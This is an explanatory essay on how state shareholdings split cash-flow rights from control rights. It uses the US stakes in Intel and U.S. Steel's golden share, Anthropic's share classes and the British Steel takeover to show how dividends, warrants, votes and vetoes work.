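# Cash-flow rights and control rights in state shareholding

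## The two kinds of right in a share

A share in a company usually gives its holder two kinds of right, a claim on the company's money and a say in its decisions. A state can hold either without the other. The United States government owns about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel but has no seat on its board. It also holds a special share in U.S. Steel that carries vetoes over company decisions but pays no dividends.

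Governments have long bought shares in companies to rescue them, to collect income from oil or minerals, or to keep some control over an industry they consider strategic. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that the US government typically took earlier stakes during wars or crises and with lawmakers' approval. In the financial crisis of the late 2000s, the government took large stakes in General Motors, Chrysler and the insurer AIG, and the news outlet SAN notes that it promised to sell down its shares once the companies had stabilised. The government has no exit plan for its stakes in Intel and the rare-earth miner MP Materials. If it may hold them indefinitely, it matters a good deal which rights it has acquired.

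### Money and votes

Cash-flow rights, the financial half of a share, are a residual claim, meaning that shareholders get what is left after the company has paid everyone else. Suppose a company closes and sells everything it has for $100 million. If it owes $70 million to banks, suppliers, staff and the tax office, its shareholders divide the remaining $30 million. If the sale raised only $60 million, they would get nothing, but limited liability means they would not have to cover the $10 million shortfall. In a company that carries on trading, these rights also cover the money shareholders receive from dividends, from buybacks (the company purchases its own shares) and from selling their shares to other investors.

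A share usually also carries a vote. Shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board appoints the chief executive, who runs the company with the other managers. Shareholders also vote on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the charter, the founding document that sets out the rights of each class of share. Nearly everything else is up to the board (the budget, a large acquisition, the chief executive's dismissal) or management (what to build, whom to hire, what to charge). Even a majority shareholder normally cannot order the company to keep a factory open, and has to elect directors who will. "Control rights" is the wider term for a holder's power over a company's decisions, whether it comes from votes, board appointments, vetoes or a requirement that the company get the holder's consent.

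Control does not rise in proportion to an investor's share of the dividends. An investor who goes from 49% to 51% of the shares gets two percentage points more of the dividends and, in most companies, the power to fill every seat on the board. Below half, control depends largely on who the other shareholders are. A holder with 20% may dominate an election if thousands of small investors hold the rest and rarely vote together, while a holder with 49% may elect nobody if a single rival has 51%. The financial claim also depends on who controls the company, because the board decides whether to pay a dividend.

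A company's charter can separate cash-flow rights from control rights by creating classes of share. Alphabet, the parent of Google, has three classes with the same claim on dividends: Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares have ten, and Class C shares, known as non-voting stock, have none. Holders of preferred stock, another common class, are paid before ordinary shareholders, often through a fixed dividend. A golden share is a special share, often a single one, that gives its holder vetoes or appointment powers out of proportion to any financial claim. U.S. Steel's golden share is formally its Class G preferred stock, and Trump states in a presidential memorandum that he holds it as president.

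### Deciding what the contract leaves open

A government could try to get what it wants from a company by contract, without owning a share. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), by the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, gives the standard account of what ownership would add. Because no contract can cover every eventuality, they divide the rights over an asset into specific rights, which the contract spells out, and residual control rights, the power to decide whatever the contract leaves open. They define ownership as having the residual control rights.

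Their model has two firms that depend on each other. Each must invest before it knows what it will need from the other, and they cannot write those investments into a contract. They bargain later, once the circumstances are clear. If the talks fail, the owner of an asset can use it as it likes, which helps the owner get a better deal. Both sides expect this, so the owner invests more and the other side invests less. Moving ownership therefore has a drawback as well as a benefit, and it makes sense for the party whose investment matters more to have the residual rights.

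A government might pay a chipmaker to build a factory under a contract that fixes the site, size and completion date. If demand for the planned chips then collapses, the company must either finish the factory as designed or refit it for a different product. The contract doesn't cover this choice, so the board makes it. A government with most of the votes could replace the directors, while one with a tenth of the votes could complain but couldn't replace them on its own. A veto over plant closures would let a government prevent a closure but not choose the product.

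A veto lets its holder stop a decision but not impose a different one. In Grossman and Hart's terms it is a specific right, because it covers only decisions listed in advance. The holder may get more by bargaining, since a company that badly needs its consent might offer something in return, but the holder cannot insist on it. The residual rights stay with whoever can elect the board.

### Two numbers for each holder

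A stake is better described by two percentages, the holder's share of the cash flows and its share of the votes, though most descriptions give only one. The wedge is the share of the votes minus the share of the cash flows. An investor with 10% of a company that has only one class of share has 10% of both, so the wedge is zero. In a company with 100 shares, the founder might hold 10 that carry ten votes each, and the public 90 that carry one each. The founder then has 10% of the cash flows and 100 of the 190 votes, about 53%, so the wedge is about 43 points. An investor who holds only non-voting stock has a negative wedge, because it has a share of the cash flows but no votes.

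A chain of companies produces a wedge without any special class of share. Suppose a state owns 51% of company A, and A owns 51% of company B. If B pays a dividend of $100 million, A receives $51 million. If A passes all of it on, the state receives 51% of that, which is $26 million:

$$0.51 \times 0.51 \approx 0.26$$

The state thus has about 26% of B's cash flows. But it elects A's board, which casts A's votes in B, and those votes are enough to elect B's board. A common convention measures control by the weakest link in the chain, which gives the state 51% of the votes in B and a wedge of 25 points. Each further link at 51% leaves control unchanged but cuts the state's financial share nearly in half, to about 13% after three links and 7% after four. Economists worry about wedges because of the private benefits of control, which are gains, including political ones, that go to the controller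 and not to the other shareholders. A controller with a small financial share bears only a small part of what these benefits cost the company.

Both percentages can change. Dilution is the fall in an existing holder's percentage when a company issues new shares to others. If a holder has 10 of 100 shares and the company sells 25 new ones to somebody else, the holder's stake falls from 10% to 8%. A warrant can increase its owner's percentage. It is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, and it carries no dividends or votes until the owner uses it. The Department of Energy, for example, agreed to defer loan payments from the mining company Lithium Americas in return for warrants on 5% of the company, CBS News reports.

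The voting percentage can also mislead, as it does with Intel. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the government's shares as non-voting, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). But Intel describes what it sold as common stock, and according to its own statement, which OPB also quotes, the government agreed to vote with the board, "with limited exceptions". So the shares do have votes, but the government has promised not to use most of them independently. That makes it a passive stake, meaning that the holder has no board seat and either has no votes or has agreed not to use them independently. The government could regain independent use of its votes if the parties agreed to change their agreement, whereas holders of true non-voting stock get votes only if the company changes the terms of the stock.

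The two percentages do not capture vetoes. Measured the same way, the U.S. Steel golden share comes to roughly zero for cash flows and zero for votes. Yet S&P Global reports that certain company actions need the president's written consent and that the government may appoint one independent director. New shares do not dilute this kind of veto, because it does not depend on the size of the holding. An ordinary block of votes can also work as a veto. If a charter requires two-thirds of the votes for a merger, any holder with 34% can stop one. A full description of a stake therefore needs both percentages, a list of the decisions the holder can block, and the board seats it can fill.

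### Four positions a state can take

With both kinds of right defined, a state's position towards any one company falls into one of four cells.

| | With control rights | Without control rights |
|---|---|---|
| **With cash-flow rights** | Both: Norway, which owns 67% of the oil company Equinor | Money only: the United States in Intel, with a passive stake of about 10% |
| **Without cash-flow rights** | Control only: the United States in U.S. Steel, with a golden share | Neither: the United States and Anthropic, which Washington taxes and can regulate but does not own |

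The borders between the cells are a little soft. Intel would no longer belong under "money only" if the exceptions to the voting agreement became broad. But the cells show differences that a single percentage hides. In July 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly sought 51% of Pure Lithium, a battery startup, and the company offered 9.9%. Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick's Federal Takeover Attempt* cites a memo by the company's lawyers that describes Commerce as "fixed on 51%". The company was offering a minority investment, while Commerce was demanding full power to choose the board. These are different kinds of stake, so it is not surprising that the two sides didn't settle on a percentage in between.

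A state in the "neither" cell can still take money from companies and restrict what they do. The federal government takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, which is a little like holding a non-voting stake of that size, except that the government gets nothing from a rise in the share price and Congress can change the rate. It can also take money by special arrangement, such as its cut of some of Nvidia's chip sales, and it can pass laws that forbid things to every company at once. Some writers on AI want to combine this cell with the one for money only. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues for public stakes with capped or suspended votes, and leaves safety to general laws that independent regulators and courts enforce. He would keep the shares away from any ministry that regulates or buys AI and put them in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned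 investment fund that holds financial assets for public purposes.

The grid sorts legal rights, which are only part of a government's influence. Before the US government owned any of its present stake in Intel, a Commerce Department lawyer warned the company's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) quotes the warning from board materials in a shareholder lawsuit, along with the advice that "rejection will have consequences". The government was still in the grid's "neither" cell, but it had leverage through grants it had yet to pay.

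Public tallies of government stakes tend to mix holdings that carry different combinations of cash-flow and control rights. Journalists looking for the current total most often cite the *Government Ownership Dashboard*, kept by the Cato Institute, a libertarian critic of the policy. It counts stock, unexercised warrants and options, and also the U.S. Steel golden share, although that share carries "no conventional economic interest". It counts each company once and leaves out stakes in single projects, as well as those held by the Development Finance Corporation, a federal investment agency that Congress authorised to buy minority stakes in 2018. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* includes that agency's deals, and one edition gives 29 deals worth $26.5 billion. The government's own record-keeping is part of the problem. A Treasury spokesperson told Fortune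 (2026) that agencies report their holdings "in different ways", depending on the legal authority for each.

By Cato's count, the total stood at 41 companies in late 2026, a figure CBS News was still using at the start of December. The CBS headline says the administration owns all 41 stakes, but this is an overstatement. Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* lists 15 deals as closed, 4 as partly closed and 22 as only announced. The total has still grown quickly. In *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism*, Lincicome (2026) counted 12 companies in February, though he included only direct equity stakes. The next candidates may be companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, Stan (2026) reports that when Trump was asked in September why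 the government did not take shares in the leading AI companies as it had in Intel, he answered "I might"; he ruled out nationalising them. By December he was also talking publicly about the possibility of a stake in Nvidia, which makes AI chips. OpenAI had already floated a 5% stake for the government, worth nearly $43 billion at the company's valuation at the time. That is more than the combined value the Council on Foreign Relations gives for the 29 deals it counts.

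## How cash-flow rights turn a public stake into money

A 5% stake in OpenAI would have been worth nearly $43 billion, but a government could not spend that value until it got cash from the company or another investor. It might do so through dividends, buybacks, a sale of its shares, warrants or preferred stock. These routes differ mainly in who decides whether and when the government is paid.

### Dividends and buybacks

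A shareholder has no claim to any particular sum until the directors declare a dividend, however profitable the company is. Once they declare it, the company owes the money like any other debt. Courts today usually let directors who act in good faith decide whether to pay a dividend. In a rare exception in 1919, the Michigan Supreme Court ordered Ford Motor Company to pay about $19 million after the Dodge brothers, minority shareholders, sued over Henry Ford's decision to put the profits into expansion.

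Growing companies tend to reinvest their profits. Shareholders can benefit, because the share price should rise if the investments are sound, but they can also become rich on paper while receiving no dividends. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its investment in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Most of this came from marking up its holdings after other investors paid a higher price in a funding round. Anthropic had not paid Amazon a dividend anywhere near that size.

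Anthropic is unlikely to start paying dividends soon. SmartAsset's *Anthropic IPO* reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and an operating loss of $1.26 billion. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, which could fund a large dividend. But its spending commitments total about $900.9 billion, much of it for computing capacity, according to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*, which summarises the final prospectus.

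Mature companies can also stop paying dividends. Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, as Phillips (2026) notes in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, so the US government's shares currently pay nothing. The government also gave up another claim on Intel's cash when it took the stake. Under a 2024 grant agreement, Intel had to give the Commerce Department a percentage of each project's free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) above certain thresholds. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August, a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), records the removal of that requirement. The projects might never have reached the thresholds, but if they had, Intel would have had to pay, whereas its board can choose whether to pay a dividend.

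In a buyback, the board decides whether to offer cash and each shareholder decides whether to take it. Suppose a company with 100 shares buys back 10 of them. If a fund that owns 10 shares sells one, it gets cash and still owns 10% of the company, or 9 of the remaining 90 shares. If the fund sells none, it gets no cash but its stake rises to about 11%.

When a listed company buys back its shares on the market, a fund that holds them can always sell, but a private company can choose whom to buy from. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes a 2025 buyback in which Anthropic let current and former staff with at least two years at the company sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million each. A public fund holding Anthropic shares would have received no money from that offer.

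### Selling the shares

A shareholder can also sell its shares to another investor without a board decision, unless a contract or the charter restricts sales. The seller, however, gives up its claim on whatever the shares earn later.

Suppose a public fund owns 100 million of a company's 1 billion shares, and each year it sells 4% of the shares it still has. The company, meanwhile, increases its total number of shares by 3% a year by issuing new ones to investors and staff. After *n* years, the fund's stake is

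$$10\% \times \left(\frac{0.96}{1.03}\right)^n$$

With a constant share price of $100, the results are:

| After | Fund's shares | Company's shares | Stake | Cash raised so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 100 million | 1,000 million | 10.0% | $0 |
| 5 years | 81.5 million | 1,159 million | 7.0% | $1.85 billion |
| 10 years | 66.5 million | 1,344 million | 4.9% | $3.35 billion |

The stake halves in ten years, though the fund sells only a third of its shares, because new issues dilute the rest. Without them, the fund would still have 6.6% of the company. The annual income also shrinks, from $400 million in the first year to $277 million in the tenth, because the fund has fewer shares to sell each year.

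If the share price instead rises by 8% a year, the annual income grows to about $554 million by the tenth year and the fund raises about $4.7 billion in total. Its remaining 4.9% is then worth about $14.4 billion, more than the original 10% was worth. The fund could therefore finance public programmes or payments to citizens for a decade and still end up richer. If the price fell, however, it could end up much poorer.

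Dilution need not reduce the value of existing holders' shares. When a company sells new shares at the market price, existing holders own a smaller part of a company that has more cash, so their shares should keep their value. They lose when the company sells new shares below the market price. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August lists this among the risks of the government's deal, because Intel was issuing the shares at a discount.

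Sellers may also have to wait. Investors in a newly listed company usually accept a lock-up, a period in which they cannot sell, so that heavy selling doesn't push down the price. Amazon and Google have to hold their existing Anthropic shares for six months to a year after the listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. A government that planned to spend the proceeds during a lock-up would have to borrow or find the money elsewhere.

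### Warrants and preferred stock

The holder of a warrant normally decides when to use it, subject to its conditions and expiry date. If the fixed price is $20 and the shares trade at $57, the holder can pay $20 for a share and sell it for $57. If the shares trade at $15, the holder has no reason to use the warrant. A government can gain from a rise in the share price without buying shares at the outset, but it gets no money until it either sells the warrant or uses it and sells the new shares.

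Amazon and Google built much of their Anthropic holdings with a related instrument, the convertible note, which is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) puts the conversion prices at about $2.09 and $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83. Amazon has converted only some of its notes, and converting all of them would have taken it to 23.8% of the company. But it is subject to a 12% ownership cap, which it chose not to waive. (The cap presumably uses a different share count, since Amazon already has more than 12% of the shares outstanding.)

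Preferred stock can come closer to a regular income. The charter or the terms of the stock set the dividend rate, and if the dividend is cumulative, the company must pay any missed dividends before it pays ordinary shareholders anything. The board can still postpone payment. During the 2008 bank rescue, the US Treasury bought preferred stock that paid 5% a year for five years and 9% after that, which gave the banks a reason to buy it back. A fixed dividend doesn't grow with the company, so a government that wants a share of a very large rise in an AI developer's value needs ordinary shares, warrants or convertible preferred stock.

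### What protects a holder without votes

Amazon and Google depend on others to run Anthropic, as a government with non-voting stock would. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company has five classes of stock, but only Class A, which it sold to the public, and Class N carry cash-flow rights. Class A shares have one vote each. Amazon and Google hold only Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one.

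An amended SEC filing two days before Anthropic's listing put Amazon's stake in the company at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%. Bercea reports that Anthropic then sold 980 million shares in the offering instead of the planned 825 million, and that the final prospectus puts Amazon's stake at 14.6%. That stake is worth about $160 billion at the offering price. Amazon had invested $13 billion, according to Infobae. These figures don't show how safe a claim of that size is without votes.

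Shareholders within a class are treated equally, so the board cannot pay a dividend to one Class N holder and leave out another. Equal treatment between classes depends on the charter. Anthropic's Class A and Class N shares have the same economic rights, so Amazon would receive the same amount per share from any dividend as a member of the public. Charters often protect holders in a share split too. Terms in one SEC filing on CapEdge require the company to split or combine both of its classes "in the same manner". Otherwise, a company could double the number of shares in one class and leave the other class with a smaller part of the profits.

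The most common anti-dilution term adjusts a warrant or convertible note for a share split, so that a warrant for one share at $20 becomes a warrant for two at $10. It doesn't prevent dilution from sales of new shares to others. A holder who wants to keep its percentage needs a right to buy part of each new issue, known as a pre-emptive right, and the terms on CapEdge expressly exclude one. Google had an option to buy Class N stock at the offering price and used all of it, for about $10 billion. Its stake rose from about 12.6% to 13.7%, on Asianet Newsable's figures from before the final pricing. A public fund would need cash to do the same, and might have none if its only assets were shares that paid no dividend. The founders' voting power isn't diluted in this way, because their single Class F share keeps 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters however many shares Anthropic issues, as Libnanews'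 *Anthropic* explains.

Class N shares generally convert to Class A when sold to a buyer with no ties to the seller, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The buyer gets a listed share with a vote, so it should pay the full market price. If the shares stayed non-voting, a holder such as Amazon might have to accept a discount, and it would have a harder time finding buyers because Class N isn't listed. This arrangement could suit a government that wants to promise not to interfere in a company but still get a good price when it sells. Anthropic plans to put Class N stock in its Public Benefit Fund, a charitable vehicle it will own, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

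The exception for votes that the law requires gives Class N holders useful protection. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law gives a class of stock a separate vote on charter amendments that would harm its particular rights, even if the class has no other votes. Amazon has 33.9% of Class N and Google 31.6%, according to Infobae's account of the amended filing, so their combined majority could block an amendment that, for example, took away the class's right to convert. A government with a few per cent of the class would have to rely on them to block it.

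Disclosure rules help a holder find out what it owns. In June 2026, when Anthropic was still private, Fortune could only estimate Amazon's stake at a percentage in the mid-to-high teens, because Amazon did not publish the figure. The public filings later included the exact percentage, Anthropic's accounts and the rights of each share class. As a listed company, Anthropic must also publish regular financial reports. A government that buys into a private company has to negotiate for such information.

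Finally, directors owe fiduciary duties, the legal duties of care and loyalty, to the company and its shareholders, including those without votes. A shareholder can sue if directors enrich themselves at the company's expense, but a suit over an ordinary commercial decision that turned out badly would be much harder to win. Anthropic's directors have even more latitude because the company is a public benefit corporation, so they must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of other people its conduct affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than investors, can also choose a majority of the board. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for its mission.

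These protections are fairly good at preventing unequal treatment, but none of them makes Anthropic pay anyone. Amazon can be relaxed about this because Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's computing services between May 2026 and April 2036. A government with the same shares would have no such contract, though it could tax the company's profits.

### What the United States got from Intel

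The government paid for its Intel stake with grant money. Intel's announcement describes a purchase of 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each, for a total of $8.9 billion. The SEC filing shows that Intel issued only 274.6 million of these shares outright, at $20.74 each, in return for $5.695 billion that the government had promised under the grant agreement. Intel put the other 158.7 million in escrow with a third party, which releases them to the government at $20 each as the government pays Intel a further $3.17 billion under Secure Enclave, a separate chip programme.

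If for any reason some of that money never reaches Intel, the government still gets half of the remaining escrowed shares for nothing, and Intel cancels the other half. In April 2026, the government directly owned only a little over 270 million shares, according to The Straits Times' *US government stake in Intel has jumped 300% to US$36 billion*, although the headline value counts all 433.3 million.

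Under the voting agreement, the government must back the board's nominees and proposals and oppose any others. Suppose another shareholder proposed a resolution urging Intel to bring back its dividend and the board opposed it. The government would normally have to vote against the resolution, even if it wanted the money. Intel lists three situations in which the government can vote as it likes:

- when the vote is about whether Intel should do something that would violate the share agreement or the warrants;
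- when a proposal seeks to end Intel's relationship with the government or would do it serious harm;
- when a proposal would seriously impair Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the deal.

The government also never has to vote in a way that would break the law. The exception for Intel's relationship with the government deserves the most attention, because officials could argue that a wide range of decisions would harm that relationship. Even this exception wouldn't let them demand a dividend.

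The agreement also barred the government from transferring any shares for the first year, until after 27 August 2026. It now allows sales only through broadly syndicated offerings, in which a group of banks places the shares with many investors. Intel's shares closed at a record $140.94 on 22 June, which made the government's 433.3 million shares worth about $61 billion. Ten days later, when the government still could not sell, Trump told CNBC, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months," as Phillips reports. On 27 November the price was $57.40, which made the stake worth close to $25 billion, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026).

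This is still almost three times the price in the agreement, and few public investments do so well in fifteen months. But the $36 billion fall from the peak shows why a government shouldn't rely on a paper gain in its budget. The government also wasn't free to sell early, because it had accepted the sales ban as part of the deal.

### The warrant on Intel's factories

The government also received warrants to buy 240.5 million more Intel shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel owns less than 51% of its foundry business, the part of the company that makes chips. The warrants expire in August 2030, five years after the deal closed.

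On paper this is purely a cash-flow right. Intel doesn't need the government's consent to sell its factories. But a sale would be expensive for the other shareholders. At $57.40 a share, the government could pay Intel $4.8 billion for stock worth $13.8 billion:

$$240.5 \text{ million} \times (\$57.40 - \$20) \approx \$9.0 \text{ billion}$$

The real gain would be a little smaller, because the new shares would lower the share price. Most of the gain would come at the expense of Intel's other shareholders, so the board has a reason to keep the factories even if selling them would otherwise make business sense. Intel warns shareholders of significant further dilution if the condition is met.

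One can defend the warrant as compensation, since the government gave Intel public money to get chips made in the United States, and taxpayers get something back if Intel sells the factories. That aim is reasonable, but the warrant is a crude way to protect the factories because its effect depends on the share price. At June's record price, the same calculation gives about $29 billion. A sale that would have added $20 billion to Intel's value would have looked bad to its shareholders in June and good in November, though the factories mattered just as much to national security in both months. With the shares below $20, when Intel might be most desperate to sell, the warrant would hardly discourage a sale.

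A veto over the sale would avoid this problem because it would work at any share price. It would also be a control right, and the government would have to take responsibility for using it. With the warrant, the government makes money if Intel does what the warrant discourages, so its financial and security interests conflict. An unconditional warrant would have given taxpayers a share of Intel's recovery without influencing what the company did with its factories.

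## How votes, board seats and golden shares give control

The government could have asked for any of several control rights, including a veto over the sale of Intel's factories. The weakest would have let it read the board's papers, and the strongest would have let it tell the managers what to do. The rights in between differ in whether the holder can initiate decisions or only block them, and in how much control they give over a company's daily operations.

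### From observing to giving orders

The table ranks the main control rights from weakest to strongest. The order is approximate, because a long list of vetoes can restrict a company more than a large block of votes does.

| Right | Can the holder stop a decision? | Can the holder start one? | Does it reach daily operations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information or an observer's seat | No | No | The holder can watch but not intervene |
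| 5% of the votes | Only in a close vote | Only by persuading other shareholders | No |
| One board seat | Only in a close vote | Only by persuading other directors | Through questions and advice |
| A blocking minority of the votes | Yes, if the decision needs a supermajority | No | No |
| A list of vetoes | Yes, if the decision is on the list | Usually not | Only where the list does |
| A majority of the votes or of the board | Yes | Yes | Through the choice of managers |
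| A power to give orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An observer attends board meetings and normally sees the same papers as the directors, but cannot vote. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. An observer may be enough for a government that mainly wants to know what a company is planning, although boards usually keep the right to exclude observers from legally sensitive discussions.

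The power of a block of votes depends on the country and the company's charter. In Britain, shareholders with 5% can make the directors call a shareholders' meeting, a holder with more than 25% can block changes to the company's constitution, and a simple majority can remove a director. In Germany, the state of Lower Saxony has 20% of the votes in Volkswagen. Major shareholder resolutions at Volkswagen need more than 80%, so Lower Saxony can block them alone.

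Small shareholders can push through changes only if other shareholders vote with them. In 2021 the investment fund Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board with about 0.02% of the shares, because some of the company's largest investors backed its candidates. A government with 5% of Anthropic could hardly do the same while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.

On a board of nine, one director can question managers, see the budget before it is final and try to persuade colleagues. Three directors can do the same with more influence, and five can outvote the rest.

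Shareholders can rarely give managers direct orders, but a government can get that power by passing a law. In April 2025 the British government used an emergency law to take control of British Steel from its Chinese owner, Jingye, and keep the blast furnaces running. It nationalised the company in July 2026. Canadian Mining Journal's *UK nationalizes British Steel, Jingye challenges legality of takeover* reports that Jingye plans to sue. A government that orders a loss-making company to keep operating will usually have to pay for it, and Jingye points to a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, which suggests that the takeover could cost £1.5 billion by 2028.

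### Whom a state's director serves

A director whom the government appoints owes the same fiduciary duties to the company and all its shareholders as any other director. A Delaware court held in 1987 that directors elected by a special class of shares owe that class no special duty. If the government wants a factory to stay open and its director honestly believes that closing it is best for the company, the director should vote to close it. Passing confidential board papers to a ministry may also breach the director's duties, unless the company has agreed.

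Shareholders have much more freedom than directors. They may use their votes and vetoes in their own interest, with some exceptions, mainly for controlling shareholders. A government that wants to put national security ahead of profit is therefore legally safer attaching a veto to its share than relying on a director to argue its case.

*Tools of Statecraft* (2026), a *Harvard Law Review* comment in favour of the U.S. Steel golden share, argues that such a share creates something like a principal-agent relationship, in which the company must act loyally in the interest of the government as a stockholder. This seems too strong, because Delaware courts generally treat the special rights of preferred stock as contractual. U.S. Steel must respect the vetoes it has granted, but it doesn't follow that its directors must put the government's wishes first on everything else.

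### The U.S. Steel golden share

Golden shares are more common in Europe than in the United States. Britain, for example, holds them in defence companies such as BAE Systems. Its BAE share limits foreign holdings and requires the chief executive to be a British citizen.

The American golden share came out of Nippon Steel's takeover of U.S. Steel. The Japanese company agreed to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023, and President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025 on national security grounds. Trump reopened the case, and in June the White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* (2025) kept the ban in place unless the companies signed a national security agreement with the government and continued to comply with it. They signed, and the takeover closed on 18 June 2025.

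U.S. Steel then issued a single Class G share. It pays no dividends, carries no votes beyond its special rights and is not transferable, according to Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*. The security agreement is confidential, though the companies have published its main terms. The charter is public, and Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reprints the article that contains the vetoes. Without written consent, U.S. Steel may not:

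- change its charter, its name, its Pittsburgh headquarters or its legal home in the United States;
- reduce, waive or delay the capital investments that the charter lists;
- close, idle or sell its Granite City plant before 18 June 2027, or any other production site before 18 June 2035, except for temporary idling or because of events beyond its control;
- fail to follow the government's recommendations on trade actions;
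- make a material acquisition of a US business that competes with it or its suppliers;
- let its average spot price over six months fall below 85% of a published index of US steel prices;
- accept direct financial help from the Japanese government, apart from loans on commercial terms and support for research in Japan;
- cut employees' base salaries before 18 June 2030;
- make material changes to where it gets its raw materials and steel, unless they are meant to benefit the company or its customers.

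The companies' summary of the deal also includes a power to block transfers of production or jobs abroad, which this article does not list separately.

Most of these items are vetoes over large, infrequent decisions, but the price floor affects more routine business. If the index averages $900 a ton over six months, U.S. Steel needs consent to sell at an average below $765. The floor would matter most in a slump, when the company might want to cut prices to keep its mills busy.

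The item on trade actions works almost like an order. Trade actions are legal steps against imports, such as a complaint that foreign mills are selling steel in the United States at unfairly low prices. If the Treasury and Commerce departments recommend one, U.S. Steel needs consent to decline. The government can therefore use its veto to start an action, so anyone reading a golden share's terms should check whether the company needs consent to act or to refuse.

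The charter voids any act taken without the required consent. This works well against a merger or a charter amendment, which exists only through its legal effect, but it would do little about a blast furnace that had already been shut down. The government would then need a court order or the remedies in the security agreement. *Tools of Statecraft* describes the rights as enforceable, but also quotes Sarah Bauerle Danzman of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, who calls the government's enforcement options "relatively weak".

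Nippon Steel still chooses most of the board, which decides everything the vetoes don't cover, so Trump goes too far in saying that the golden share gives him "total control". Techdirt also overstates the vetoes when it describes them as covering executive pay. The company may not cut base salaries, but the president has no say over bonuses or pay rises.

### Trump's personal role

While Trump is president, the charter requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee". At any other time, the Treasury and Commerce departments must give that consent. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* contrasts this with the usual arrangement, in which a government holds the power through its institutions. According to Spotlight PA (2025), the White House said that the share was "not granted to Trump specifically, but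 to whoever the president is". The charter's wording contradicts this. A later president would have to work through the two departments, but would also appoint the people who run them.

In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, dated 20 November 2025, Trump (2025) delegated much of the work, naming William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, as his designee. He also used the share's right to appoint one director, choosing David Shapiro, a senior lawyer at the Commerce Department. Both men serve for as long as they work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. The vetoes listed above come from the fifth version of U.S. Steel's charter, but the letter cites a sixth, so the company has since revised it.

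Nippon Steel may appoint up to eight directors, so Shapiro can easily lose a vote. Two of the eight must be independent US citizens, and the government can object to either of them. A lawyer at Morrison Foerster (2025) called a direct federal right to appoint a director "extremely rare". The security agreement also sets up a committee of three independent directors, who supervise compliance, approve important decisions on trade measures, and report to both the board and the government. The committee is probably worth more to the government than Shapiro's single vote, because it gives officials regular information from inside the company.

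The published terms describe the government's director as independent, which presumably means independent of Nippon Steel, since Shapiro works for the Commerce Department. If the department wanted to keep a loss-making plant open, his job there might conflict with his duty to U.S. Steel as a director. Kimmitt, by contrast, can refuse consent on the government's behalf without owing the company a director's duties.

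### The Granite City plant

The first test came within three months, in September 2025, when U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City Works, a plant in Illinois near St. Louis, from November. *Tools of Statecraft* says the plan would have put 800 employees out of work, but according to AIST's *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025), the company had told them it would keep paying them. Commerce Secretary Lutnick warned the chief executive, David Burritt, that the administration would not allow the shutdown. On 19 September the company reversed its decision and said it would supply the plant with slabs "indefinitely".

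The White House said it blocked the decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority" (quoted in Transport Topics, 2025), though many accounts say more loosely that Trump used the share. The legal difference between threatening to use the share and using it is small, because U.S. Steel needed written consent to idle the plant. The government could stop it by doing nothing, and after Lutnick's warning the company had little reason to expect consent. U.S. Steel might have argued that the shutdown was a temporary idling, which the charter allows, but it backed down without testing that argument.

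The threat was probably not the only reason. The local member of Congress, Nikki Budzinski, credited a pressure campaign, and the company may not have wanted a public fight with the government so soon after the takeover. Still, the charter named the plant and protected it until a fixed date, which must have made the government's position much easier to defend. U.S. Steel and its Japanese owner also pay to keep the plant running, whereas the British government had to pay at British Steel.

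In June 2026, a reporter asked Lutnick whether the government had used the share in the year since the takeover. "A little bit," he said, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*. He summed up the approach as "noses in, fingers out" and suggested that a formal veto had not been necessary because the two sides had always worked things out, sometimes in a short phone call between Burritt and Lutnick or Trump.

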